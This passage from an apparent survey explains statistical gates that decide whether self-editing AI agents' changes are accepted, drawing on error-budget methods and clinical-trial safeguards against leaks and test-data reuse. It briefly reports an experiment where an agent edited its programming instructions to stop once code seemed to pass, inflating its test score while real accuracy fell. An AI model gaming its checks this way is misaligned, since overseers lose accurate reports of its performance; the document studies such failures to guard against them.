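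The proof is just a sum of the permitted losses. The current version is at most ε below the current reference, which is at most one tolerance below the previous reference, and so on back to the start. If ε is two points and the reference is replaced four times with a tolerance of one point each time, an ability that began at 80% can't fall below 74%, however many updates the agent makes. If the gate instead allowed a two-point loss from the latest version at each update, the ability could fall to zero within a thousand updates.

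Testing for a small tolerance takes many tasks. If the new reference is exactly as good as the old one and the tolerance is one point, Lonkar's planning formula requires about 420,000 tasks per measure at the first test, with three measures and an overall error budget of 5%. That is before any allowance for mistakes by the evaluator. Much of this number comes from using bounds that hold however often the two versions disagree. If they disagreed on a tenth of tasks, an ordinary paired test with similar error rates would need about 26,000. That is still a lot for an agent whose tasks take an hour each, so a developer would do better to replace the reference rarely, and only with a version that is clearly better.

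The tolerances can also be added together only if every bridge test uses the same measure and draws on the same population of tasks. If users start asking for different things, the tolerances can no longer be added together. The same weakness made the gate fail in Feng and colleagues' last simulation. Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent.

### Making gains outweigh possible losses

A gate that compares candidates only with the latest version can also avoid bio-creep in the overall score, if it requires a gain large enough to cover any loss it permits. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* works out how large that gain must be when an agent edits its harness in response to tasks it has failed.

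Let Z be the share of tasks that the current agent fails, and let δ be the largest average change the gate allows on tasks it already solves. In the worst case all of that change is for the worse, which costs (1 − Z)δ of the overall score. The gain from failed tasks, λ, also measured as a share of all tasks, therefore has to satisfy

λ > (1 − Z)δ

With a failure rate of 30% and a permitted change of 0.05, the gain must exceed 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Out of 1,000 tasks, the agent solves 700 and might lose 35 of them, so the edit has to fix more than 35 of the 300 failures, or about 12%.

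The gate can only estimate these quantities, so the paper's "Two-Gate" rule subtracts an allowance for error in each estimate and accepts an edit only if the guaranteed gain is still positive. The guaranteed gains add up over successive edits, with a stated probability that all of them hold. This protects the average across all tasks, but the permitted losses could fall on the same kind of task every time while gains elsewhere make up for them, so Lonkar's separate tests for protected abilities would still be necessary.

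The rule also creates a ceiling. Suppose an agent solves 96% of its tasks and the permitted change δ is again 0.05. The possible loss is 0.96 × 0.05, or 4.8% of all tasks, but only 4% of tasks are left to fix, so even an edit that fixed every remaining failure and broke nothing would not pass. If each task counts as either solved or failed, the agent stops improving at a success rate of 1/(1 + δ), or about 95.2%, and measurement errors lower this ceiling further.

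The ceiling arises because the rule counts the largest permitted loss against every candidate edit. A second rule, "Measured-margin", instead counts the losses measured in each candidate's own test, plus an allowance for error. An edit that fixes half of the remaining failures and breaks nothing can then pass, if the test is precise enough.

That precision gets harder to achieve as the agent improves, because the remaining gains shrink. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proves that, for a fixed failure rate, the worst-case number of test runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one. With a failure rate of 30% and a gap of 0.01, the proven minimum is only three runs, so the theorem is no guide to how many runs a developer would actually need.

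An experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, suggests that a lack of test data can stop progress well before it reaches any ceiling. Three ways of generating harness edits produced 96 outputs each. The target was a gain of at least 0.05 from failed tasks and an average change of at most 0.50 on solved ones. On a separate audit, between 26% and 39% of the outputs appeared to reach it, but the gate, which had 48 tasks for each decision, accepted two of the 288. One rejected edit had an estimated gain of 0.146 from failed tasks, but its lower confidence bound was 0.038, below the required 0.05. Fresh runs on the audit tasks later supported an overall improvement of at least 5.6 percentage points.

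The target was far looser than the theory requires. With a permitted change of 0.50, a gain of 0.05 is guaranteed to outweigh the possible losses only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks. Many of the edits that appeared to reach the target may therefore not have been improvements overall, and the gate may have missed fewer good edits than the audit figures suggest.

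## Spending one error budget over many changes

An agent that runs for years may propose thousands of changes. If the gate tests every candidate at the 5% level, it will eventually accept a useless one. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so it doesn't work here because nobody knows that number in advance. But a developer can still limit the total error by making the tests gradually stricter.

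### Levels that add up to 5%

Let δ (delta) be the error budget for the system's whole lifetime, say 0.05, and let k count the tests. Wu and colleagues suggest running test k at the level

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

The first test then runs at the 2.5% level, the second at 0.83%, the tenth at 0.045% and the hundredth at 0.0005%. These levels never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), each term cancels part of the next when the levels are added. The first K levels add up to δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], so the gate has used 99% of its budget after 99 tests.

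The union bound says that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. So if each useless candidate has at most an αₖ chance of passing its test, and the αₖ sum to at most δ, the chance that the gate ever accepts a useless candidate is at most δ.

*An Exhaustive ADDIS Principle for Online FWER Control* (Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath, 2024) traces this method, called alpha spending, to Foster and Stine (2008). Drug trials use a method of the same name, but to divide the permitted error among repeated looks at one hypothesis rather than among different hypotheses, as this gate does.

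Other schedules work, but because the total is fixed, one that raises the level for some tests must lower it for others. A developer who commits to a maximum of K tests can give each one δ/K. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) makes the level for the kth test proportional to 1/[k log²(k + 1)], which shrinks more slowly in the long run than the level Wu and colleagues use. It is about six times as high as theirs at the thousandth test, but only a little over half as high at the tenth.

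### Why failed tests count

The developer has to fix each test's level before seeing that test's data, though the level may depend on the results of earlier tests. If the developer could choose the level afterwards, it could run every test, spend nothing on the disappointing ones, and put the whole 5% on the first p-value below 0.05. It would stay within its budget on paper while actually testing every candidate at the 5% level until one passed. With twenty useless candidates, the chance of a false acceptance would be 64%.

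Failed tests use up the budget for a similar reason, because the developer takes the risk by running the test, whatever the result. If each failure restored the 2.5% to the budget, the developer could keep testing at that level until something passed. With twenty useless candidates, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 40%.

When the gate accepts a candidate, it can reuse the significance level from that test. If the candidate was better, the test carried no risk of a false acceptance. If it wasn't, the gate has already made a false acceptance, and further ones don't raise the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one. Fischer and colleagues report that procedures that reuse the level this way still have low power, because as the levels shrink, so does the chance of passing a test and getting the level back. More powerful procedures also return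 the level when a p-value is very large, but they require independent p-values, which are hard to ensure when an agent designs each candidate in response to earlier results.

Wu and colleagues turn these principles into a procedure. The developer freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule, permanently records the level for the next test, and only then looks at any test data. An interrupted test still uses up its level, and restarting the program doesn't reset the count.

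### The Statistical Gödel Machine

This procedure is part of the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which Wu and colleagues proposed in October 2025 and revised in 2026. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. SGM requires a statistical certificate instead of a proof.

Let Hₖ mean that candidate k is no better than the incumbent, and let Aₖ mean that the gate accepts it. A valid certificate has to satisfy

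P(Aₖ given everything that happened before test k) ≤ αₖ whenever Hₖ is true

A paired test on fresh tasks can do this, and so can an e-process. The theorem then states that

P(the gate ever accepts a candidate that is no better) ≤ δ

The agent may use all its past results to design the next candidate, and the results of different tests may be related. Each test only has to be valid for the candidate it is used on. With δ at 0.05, if the scoring rule and the population of tasks also stay the same, there is at least a 95% chance that the system's true average score never falls.

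The theorem doesn't guarantee any progress, since a gate that rejects every change also satisfies it. It also doesn't limit how much harm a false acceptance can do. And it covers only the comparison between the two versions being tested, so an agent could accept a real improvement that leads to a dead end and miss a change that would have made better ones possible.

The certificate also applies only to what was tested. Suppose an agent trains a model with a lower learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training) and the model passes. This is evidence for that model, but not that the lower rate is generally better, because another training run with different random choices might turn out worse. To certify the training method, the developer would have to compare many pairs of runs.

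In the 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues no longer count two of the original experiments, on image classification and a simulated spacecraft landing, as certified improvements, because the statistical bounds in the original graphs didn't support the decisions to accept the changes. For another image experiment, they now report a gain of 1.5 percentage points from a matched comparison. A comparison with a different baseline had given 5.5 points.

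### What the gate prevented

The revision includes a new test in which the true quality of every version is known. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals, and its score is the share of answers within 0.001 of the truth. It starts with 16 intervals, and each round proposes a nearby number between 8 and 64. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. Under "screening alone", the program accepts any proposed number that does better on eight sampled problems. The two stricter rules add a confirmation test with up to 1,024 further comparisons.

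| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

SGM prevented many errors, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons as screening alone to gain less than two points. The ordinary 5% test did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. When Wu and colleagues required answers to be within 0.0001, screening alone made no errors either. All three rules that allowed changes then ended with the same score, so the extra comparisons brought no benefit.

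In a second set of simulations, SGM did worse than the ordinary test. In the simplest version, 25% of the candidates were strong improvements, 20% were weak ones, 30% had no effect, and the remaining 25% were harmful. When a strong improvement was worth 0.25 units, the average total gain was 1.30 with the ordinary test and 1.25 with SGM. When it was worth 0.10, the ordinary test gained 0.12 and SGM gained 0.03, about three-quarters less.

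SGM reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. Under the ordinary test, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change.

The ordinary test looks so good partly because the runs were short. The test checked the evidence at only three points, and a change with no effect had about a 1% chance of passing, well below the nominal 5%. About four such changes per run got through screening, which explains the 4% error rate. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the same test would have about a 60% chance of at least one false acceptance, while SGM's limit would still be 5%. A lifetime budget is therefore most useful for systems that change far more often than those in the simulations.

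Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on a real image classifier, using ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the current model, each with a different learning rate, and chose one to test on 25,000 randomly drawn images.

In the first round, the chosen copy was right on 3,941 images that the current model got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current model got right. The gate accepted this gain of 11.9 points. In the second round, the chosen copy looked 0.4 points better during development, but in the test it was right on 401 images that the current model got wrong and wrong on 405 that the current model got right, so the gate rejected it. On a separate set of images, the original model scored 65.4%, the accepted copy 77.4%, and the rejected copy 0.04 points more than the accepted one.

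On a real model, the two tests took about a minute of computing, compared with four hours for training. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same two decisions, though, and the trial was much too short to measure an error rate.

### What later tests cost

As the levels shrink, later candidates need stronger evidence. For a simple test with a fixed number of tasks, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient to accept a true gain of μ with probability at least 1 − β:

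n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of five percentage points (μ = 0.05), 80% power (β = 0.2) and an error budget of 0.05, this gives:

| Test number | Level | Sufficient number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 8,100 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 13,100 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 18,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 23,100 |

The significance level falls about a hundredfold each time the number of tests grows tenfold, but the required sample size rises by only about 5,000 tasks. Shrinking gains are a bigger problem, because if the hundredth candidate is 2.5 points better instead of five, it needs about 72,600 tasks. The formula is pessimistic because it allows for very noisy scores. If the two versions disagree on a tenth of tasks, an ordinary paired test needs roughly 300 tasks for the first candidate and 1,100 for the hundredth.

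A developer with a fixed number of tasks for each test loses power instead. The next table is for a candidate that wins 55% of contested tasks, with at most 512 contested tasks per test. The last column is a theoretical maximum for any test at that level.

| Test | Power of the SGM simulation's bet | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| Any, at a constant 5% level | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First under SGM | 23.6% | 62.0% |
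| Second | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the problem is that the gambler stakes 20% of their wealth on a candidate for which the best stake is 10%. But even a perfect test would usually reject this candidate on the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues also tried a mixture of six stakes, which did even worse, with a power of 1.7% on the tenth attempt.

Since early tests are cheaper, it makes sense to use them for the largest gains. An experiment by Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, supports this. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts types of forest cover, for 200 rounds. Three of the gates used the same kind of paired test on the same 2,000 examples, but at different levels. The results are from 30 runs:

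| Gate | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| REUSE, with most of the 5% spent early | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 |

REUSE, the method Sun and colleagues propose, assigns each first-round candidate an error of 0.16%, fifty times as much as equal division does, although it reserves part of this for estimating the size of the gain. Later candidates get much less. The larger early share probably explains most of REUSE's advantage over equal division, because a poor starting program offers large improvements early on. With 10,000 examples, the difference nearly disappeared, and equal division reached 6.9 points compared with 7.2 for the other two.

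### When the budget runs out

SGM's budget can become too small to use, though it never reaches zero. Suppose each test has ten contested tasks, and every candidate is a real improvement that wins 70% of them in the long run. At the first test, nine wins are enough. From the second to the sixth, a candidate has to win all ten. From the seventh onwards, even ten wins are not enough, because a useless candidate would win all ten 0.098% of the time and the permitted error has fallen to 0.089%. On average, the gate accepts about 0.3 candidates in its lifetime.

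Wu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Suppose that no result is ever more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for a useless one, where C is a fixed number. The candidate's chance of passing is then at most C times a useless candidate's chance, or Cαₖ. Adding this up over all tests gives

expected number of acceptances, ever ≤ Cδ

The gate will therefore accept only finitely many changes, even if the agent keeps proposing good ones forever. With ten contested tasks and a 70% win rate, C is 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, so the limit is about 1.4 acceptances. For tests with up to 512 contested tasks, C could be as large as 2⁵¹², so the theorem gives no useful limit on the number of acceptances.

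A developer can avoid this by using larger tests over time. By the formula for sample size, adding about 5,000 tasks each time the number of tests grows tenfold would keep the power to detect a five-point gain at 80% indefinitely. But the developer can't reset the budget when it gets low and still claim the original lifetime guarantee.

Sengupta's system builds on SGM. Once the error budget is used up, its gate accepts no more edits to the harness, although the system keeps updating how it chooses among its strategy instructions. Sengupta accepts that the gate may refuse every edit indefinitely, because the design puts safety before progress. The system can still submit its best solution to a task even if the gate rejects the harness edit that produced it, so good work isn't wasted. However, Sengupta left the gate out of the live software-engineering runs because it took too long, and doesn't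 prove that the complete system is safe.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

If occasional bad changes are tolerable, a developer can limit their share of accepted changes instead of trying to prevent all of them. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) uses the false discovery rate for experiments that keep adding new treatments, because the number of tests is unknown. Park et al. (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, recommend a similar method for successive updates to a language model. A better reason to limit the share is that it allows more statistical power, because each accepted change makes room for a little more error. An unknown number of tests isn't a sufficient reason, since a schedule that shrinks the error allowed for each successive test can handle that too.

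*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, November 2026) applies this idea to agents that edit their own harnesses. Its gate, TRUST, limits the "false evolution rate", the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true score by at least a chosen tolerance. In the main experiments, the limit is 30% and the tolerance is ten percentage points.

In round t, TRUST tests the candidate at the level

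αₜ = ρₜ × Bₜ × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1)

unless this exceeds a fixed maximum. Bₜ is the remaining budget, ρₜ is the fraction of it to spend, and Rₜ₋₁ is the number of updates accepted so far. The gate then deducts αₜ/(Rₜ₋₁ + 1) from the budget, whether the candidate passes or not.

A budget of 0.30 spread evenly over 30 rounds gives each round 0.01. With that 0.01, the gate tests at the 1% level before the first acceptance and can test at the 6% level after five acceptances, if the maximum allows it.

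This works because a false acceptance matters less when there are many other accepted updates. If the gate has already accepted five updates, a bad sixth can make up at most a sixth of the final total. The chance of accepting a bad candidate is at most αₜ, so this candidate adds at most αₜ/6 to the expected share of bad updates. The gate deducts exactly that amount from the budget, and the deductions can't total more than the original budget.

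A language model adjusts ρₜ to give more of the error budget to candidates that look promising. It must do this before the test, so the guarantee holds even if its judgement is poor. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with the model and 43.8% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

TRUST counts every accepted update, including those that make no difference, and a tolerance of ten points makes harmless edits relatively easy to pass. An agent that made many harmless edits would then face looser tests for its later, riskier ones. Feng and colleagues took care to avoid this weakness in their bad approval ratio.

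### The assumption about reused data

TRUST draws up to 40 examples per round from a pool of 200 and then returns them to the pool. After ten rounds, it has used nearly 90% of the pool at least once. An agent that has learned from these examples may do better on them than on new ones, so the gate requires stronger evidence when it is likely to draw a used example.

The guarantee depends on this correction being large enough. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues assume that an update that truly loses at least ten points will, on average, still appear to lose at least eight on reused examples. They give no way to check this assumption from the data. In a separate stress test, an agent used the same 20 examples to design and test its edits, and accepted any edit that raised the score. Its measured gain reached 24 points, while its score on new examples fell two points below where it started.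 The distortion can therefore be far larger than two points, although this test was much harsher than the main experiments.

### How TRUST performed

Gao and colleagues compared five gates using two language models and three sets of tasks, two in reading comprehension and one in programming. They did five runs of 30 rounds for each combination of model and task set. They judged each accepted update on 300 separate examples and counted it as false if it didn't raise the score, which is a stricter definition than TRUST's own. The table gives averages over the six combinations. PACE is ZayxShawn's gate, which tests each candidate at the 5% level, and the two SGM gates differ in the statistical bound they use.

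| Gate | Final gain, in percentage points | False share of accepted updates | Largest fall in score during a run, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Bernstein bound | 0.0 | none accepted | 0.00 |
| SGM, Hoeffding bound | 2.8 | 0% | 0.00 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 0.05 |

One greedy run shows how a false acceptance happens. In round 17, the agent changed its instructions for programming problems so that it would stop once its program seemed to pass the first example. The greedy gate accepted the change because it raised the score on the 40 test problems from 60.5% to 64.5%, with four wins and two losses. But the score on the 300 separate problems fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

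TRUST clearly improves on greedy acceptance, but its advantage over PACE is smaller. It gained 2.4 points more than PACE on average and had a slightly higher share of false acceptances. The standard errors imply that TRUST made false acceptances in two of its 30 runs and PACE in one, so the experiment can't show which makes fewer errors.

The comparison with SGM provides little evidence about lifetime budgets in general. Gao and colleagues gave the SGM gates a generous error budget of 50%, but at most 40 examples per test. With the Hoeffding bound, a candidate needs a measured gain of about 32 points to pass the first test and 52 to pass the thirtieth. A paired test would have required much smaller gains at the same error levels.

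The starting agents also had deliberate faults. On one set of tasks, the agent's instructions were to answer every question with the title of the first article it saw. These faults made large improvements easy to find, so the gains would probably be smaller for an agent that already works well.

Which updates TRUST accepts also depends heavily on the tolerance. In Gao and colleagues' test of one model on one set of tasks, TRUST accepted no updates when the tolerance was zero. When it was 15 points, 58% of the accepted updates were not improvements. The guarantee doesn't limit losses smaller than the tolerance, so TRUST could in principle allow bio-creep, although scores hardly fell in these experiments.

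### Lifetime, windowed and proportional limits

The three kinds of guarantee allow very different numbers of errors over a long run. The table applies the settings from the experiments to a system that tests 1,000 candidates, one per step. SGM counts any change that isn't an improvement as an error, while the other two allow small losses.

| Limit | What it restricts | Errors it allows over 1,000 tests | Effect of repeated failures |
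|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (SGM, 5%) | The chance of any error | At most a 5% chance of one or more | Tests keep getting stricter |
| Windowed (Feng and colleagues, 0.2 errors per 15 steps) | The expected number of errors in a recent period | About 13 on average | The allowance returns as old tests leave the window |
| Proportional (TRUST, 30%) | The expected share of errors among accepted changes | About 30 if the gate accepts 100 changes | Tests don't loosen until the gate accepts something |

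A proportional limit is more lenient only when the gate also accepts good changes. If every candidate is bad, any acceptance makes the share of errors among accepted changes 100%, so the chance of accepting even one can't exceed the limit.

A developer could also combine the limits. For example, it could set a small lifetime budget for edits to an agent's payment tools, where one bad change could be serious, and a proportional limit for edits to the agent's writing style.

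### Why trials can start again

Each new drug trial gets its own 5% error budget, so medicine has no lifetime limit on false positives. Companies can't afford to run hundreds of trials on useless drugs in the hope that one will pass, but an agent may be able to test hundreds of useless edits in a day.

Platform trials resemble a self-improving agent more closely, because they can add new treatments while running. Fischer and colleagues mention some of these trials, and successive changes to a machine-learning model, as applications of error control over an open-ended series of tests.

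A developer could copy ordinary trials by giving an agent a new 5% error budget every year. This would stop the tests from becoming impossibly strict, but over ten years the chance of at least one false acceptance could reach about 40%. The developer would have to describe the guarantee as 5% a year, not 5% over the life of the system.

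## Keeping test results from shaping the next change

An error budget limits false acceptances only if each test is valid, and a leak of earlier results can make a test invalid. In a drug trial, doctors who hear how the drug is doing may recruit or treat patients differently, so organizers restrict who sees interim results. In software, a developer who sees the scores may build the next candidate around quirks of the test data. Restricting access to results is harder with a self-editing agent, because the agent changes when a candidate passes and so learns the outcome of every test.

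### Operational bias

Operational bias is distortion caused by people acting on interim results they should not have seen. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline for reporting adaptive trials, warns that doctors may start to treat patients in the two groups differently, or judge outcomes and report side effects in a way that favours one group. Speculation about the results can be enough to cause this bias. ICH gives the example of doctors and patients who hear of a small or unfavourable early effect and mistake it for reliable evidence that the drug doesn't work. Fewer patients then enrol, and more of those already in the trial stop taking the drug or drop out.

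No alpha-spending function corrects for this. Suppose a trial of a useless drug analyses its results halfway through and again at the end, using an O'Brien-Fleming type spending function with a total error rate of 5%. After the halfway analysis, a rumour spreads that the drug works, and doctors who can guess which patients are taking it score them a little more generously. If this raises the average z-score of the second half from 0 to 0.5, the chance of a false positive nearly doubles, to just under 10%, even though the trial followed its spending function exactly.

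The spending function assumes that a useless drug's later results are due to chance alone. A statistician would have to know the size of the extra 0.5 to adjust for it, and nobody recorded how much more generous the doctors became. ICH calls the effects of such knowledge on people's behaviour "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". Enrolling more patients makes the problem worse. It reduces the chance variation but not the doctors' generosity, which is then more likely to be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

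Blinding keeps doctors and patients from knowing who is taking the drug, which stops this kind of favouritism if nobody can guess. Doctors could still recruit healthier or sicker patients after hearing a rumour, and the trial's final figure would then average the drug's effects on two different groups of people.

### Monitoring committees and limited disclosure

ICH's main defence is an independent data monitoring committee, whose members review the interim results and have no conflict of interest and no part in running the trial. A separate group of statisticians prepares the analyses. The committee normally sends the sponsor a recommendation, such as to continue or to adopt a particular sample size, without the results behind it. The recommendation goes to designated staff who don't work on the trial. In its 2019 guidance, the FDA also asks for a written plan stating who sees which data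 and when, according to *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*.

A recommended change can reveal the results behind it. Suppose a trial plans to enroll 400 patients, enough to detect a ten-point fall in blood pressure, and its protocol makes any new target inversely proportional to the square of the fall observed so far. If the sponsor announces a new target of 625, anyone who knows the rule can work out that the observed fall was 10 × √(400/625), or 8 points.

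A rule with only two possible targets, such as 400 and 700, would reveal much less. ICH also suggests keeping the details of the rule in a confidential document and telling hospitals only that the trial has not yet reached its target. The ACE statement quotes a propranolol trial's plan, under which the committee doesn't tell the sponsor the exact increase. Only the independent statistician, the team that assigns patients to treatments and the drug's suppliers learn the number.

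Even an announcement that a trial will continue reveals that its results have not crossed a stopping threshold. Broglio, Stivers and Berry (2014), in *Predicting clinical trial results based on announcements of interim analyses*, estimated how much this information changed the forecast for a trial of bevacizumab in colon cancer. Without news from the interim analyses, they put the trial's chance of success at 47.5% and its chance of stopping for futility at 20.4%. Given that it had continued past three interim analyses, they put those chances at 48.0% and 7.4%. The trial eventually ended without a significant result. Although the news barely changed the forecast of success in this case, investors sometimes react strongly to such announcements. Shares in Oncothyreon fell by more than 40% after an announcement that a trial of its cancer treatment would continue.

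The ACE statement cites two reviews of published adaptive trials. The reports of 52 of 68 trials (76%) in one review and 151 of 251 (60%) in the other disclosed no methods for limiting operational bias at interim analyses. Some of these trials may have had safeguards that went unreported, but readers can't tell which.

### A leak that ended a trial

*Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes LIGHT, a trial that ended early because of a leak. It followed 8,910 overweight or obese patients to find out whether a weight-loss drug increased the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. Before approving the drug, the FDA wanted an analysis after a quarter of the expected events to rule out a doubling of the risk. The trial was then supposed to continue until 378 events had occurred and rule out a 40% increase.

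A small team at the sponsor, Orexigen, could use the first results to apply for approval, provided the results stayed confidential until the trial ended. There had been 35 events among patients taking the drug and 59 among a nearly equal number taking a placebo, a 41% reduction in risk. Orexigen made the results public in a patent filing in March 2015, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Cardiovascular safety of naltrexone-bupropion combination remains uncertain after termination of trial*. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* adds that, according to the FDA, Orexigen had also shared them widely within the company and with business partners. The trial's academic leaders recommended stopping it, and Orexigen agreed.

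The leaked figure was probably far too favourable. By the halfway analysis, which the committee carried out before the leak became public, the totals were 90 events with the drug and 102 with the placebo. Between the two analyses, therefore, more events had occurred with the drug (55) than with the placebo (43). Doctors who acted on the early figure would have been responding largely to chance.

LIGHT used an O'Brien-Fleming type spending function to monitor for benefit or harm, but this could not keep the trial going once the results were public. The trial ended without ruling out a 40% increase in risk, and Nissen and colleagues concluded that the drug's cardiovascular safety was still uncertain. The case shows how seriously trial leaders take a leak, but not how much doctors' behaviour changes afterwards.

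### Using the same test data again

A manufacturer can run a new program on the same 400 labelled X-rays as the old one at almost no cost, whereas collecting 400 new ones is expensive. Rumours don't affect stored images, but they might affect human graders, who therefore shouldn't know which version produced the answer they are grading. Reusing test data lets the results influence the next candidate program instead of the next patients.

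Every test set has quirks. Suppose that, by chance, most of the misplaced feeding tubes in the 400 X-rays come from one hospital's scanner. A program that treats images from this scanner as suspicious will score higher on the test but work no better on other X-rays. A developer who keeps whatever raises the score will tend to end up with such programs, even without intending to cheat. A Bonferroni correction for the number of tests isn't enough, because it assumes that the developer chose the candidates without learning anything from the test data.

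Two methods from 2015 limit what the developer can learn from test results. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which contestants submit many entries to the same test. It reports a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds that score to the nearest step. If the step is one point and the best score is 80%, the Ladder reports 80% for an entry that scores 80.6% and 82% for one that scores 81.7%. This hides small differences, which are the most likely to be noise.

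The reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, compares a program's score on the developer's own data with its score on the hidden test set. If the two roughly agree, the developer gets only the first score, which it already knew. If they differ, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed allowance. The noise makes it hard to learn about individual test cases.

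### One bit per test

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a team that includes four FDA researchers, argue in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that methods of both kinds need impractically large test sets to guarantee protection. Their approach is designed for the smaller sets common in medicine. It tells the developer only whether the gate accepted each candidate, without giving a score, p-value or confidence interval.

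This makes it possible to count everything the developer could have learned. The first candidate doesn't depend on the test data at all. There are two possible second candidates, one for each verdict on the first. There are four possible third candidates and 512 possible tenth ones. Ten proposals therefore make a tree of

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

possible hypotheses, although the developer tests only ten of them.

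In principle, the developer could write down all 1,023 possible changes before running any test. None would then depend on the test data, so an ordinary test would be valid for each one, and a Bonferroni correction for all 1,023 would cover whichever ten the developer reached. Nobody has to write out the tree in practice, because the argument requires only that the developer learns nothing about the test data except the verdicts. It holds even if the developer deliberately tries to exploit the verdicts.

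The correction reduces power considerably. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, each test must use a significance level of about 0.005%. With 100 contested tasks, a candidate needs 70 wins to pass, compared with 64 if the developer had fixed all ten candidates beforehand and 59 for a single test. A candidate that wins 70% of contested tasks in the long run would pass about 55% of the time, rather than 92% at the 64-win threshold or 99% at the 59-win threshold.

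### Recycling unused error

Feng and colleagues recover some of this power by recycling error probability. Each hypothesis in the tree starts with a share of the total error probability. When the gate accepts a candidate, its share passes to the candidates the developer may propose next. As with a lifetime error budget, reusing an accepted candidate's share doesn't raise the family-wise error rate.

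The shares don't have to be equal. A developer who expects every candidate to pass can give the whole 5% to the first one and, after each acceptance, pass it to the next. Ten good candidates in a row could then each be tested at the full 5% level. But the first rejection would leave no error probability for later candidates, so the gate could never accept another one.

Power also improves if the gate accounts for how similar the candidates are. If one version of a program has failed, a nearly identical version will probably fail on the same data, so testing it adds little to the overall error rate. For the same reason, repeated looks at a drug trial raise the error rate less than independent tests do. The fixed-sequence method of Feng and colleagues calculates how much the tests of versions since the last acceptance overlap and relaxes those versions' thresholds accordingly.

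In their most powerful method, the developer specifies in advance how it would update the program if it ignored the verdicts, for instance by retraining on all the data so far with fixed settings. The gate scores these hypothetical versions in secret and never accepts or deploys them. The developer's real candidates pass more easily the more closely they resemble the hypothetical versions, because a close resemblance means the verdicts can have had little influence on them. A developer who follows the plan exactly needs a correction roughly proportional to the number of tests instead of the size of the tree.

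### What happened in the experiments

In the first simulation, a developer tried to exploit the gate's verdicts. The program began with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, each altering the weight of an irrelevant variable, and whenever the gate accepted one, went further in the same direction. The test set had only 100 cases, and the permitted family-wise error rate was 10%.

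A gate that tested every change at the 10% level without correction accepted at least one harmful change in 75% of 400 runs. The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. By the end, the gate's tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. All the corrected methods kept the error rate within 10%.

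The uncorrected gate also released only one bit per test, so coarse feedback doesn't protect a test set without a matching correction. But the simulation doesn't show how much of the damage came from the developer's learning. In fifty independent tests of useless changes at the 10% level, at least one change would pass 99.5% of the time, even if the developer learned nothing from the results.

The second simulation measured power. A developer retrained a model as new cases arrived and tested up to 15 versions on the same 800 cases, submitting one only if its estimated chance of passing was above 50%. After each acceptance, the required AUC gain over the original model rose by 0.01.

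| Method | Average number of versions accepted |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction only | 2 |
| With recycling | 4.5 |
| With recycling and the fixed-sequence method | 5 |
| With recycling and hypothetical updates | 5.5 |

Recycling accounts for most of the improvement. The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the hypothetical updates and 0.75 with the Bonferroni correction alone.

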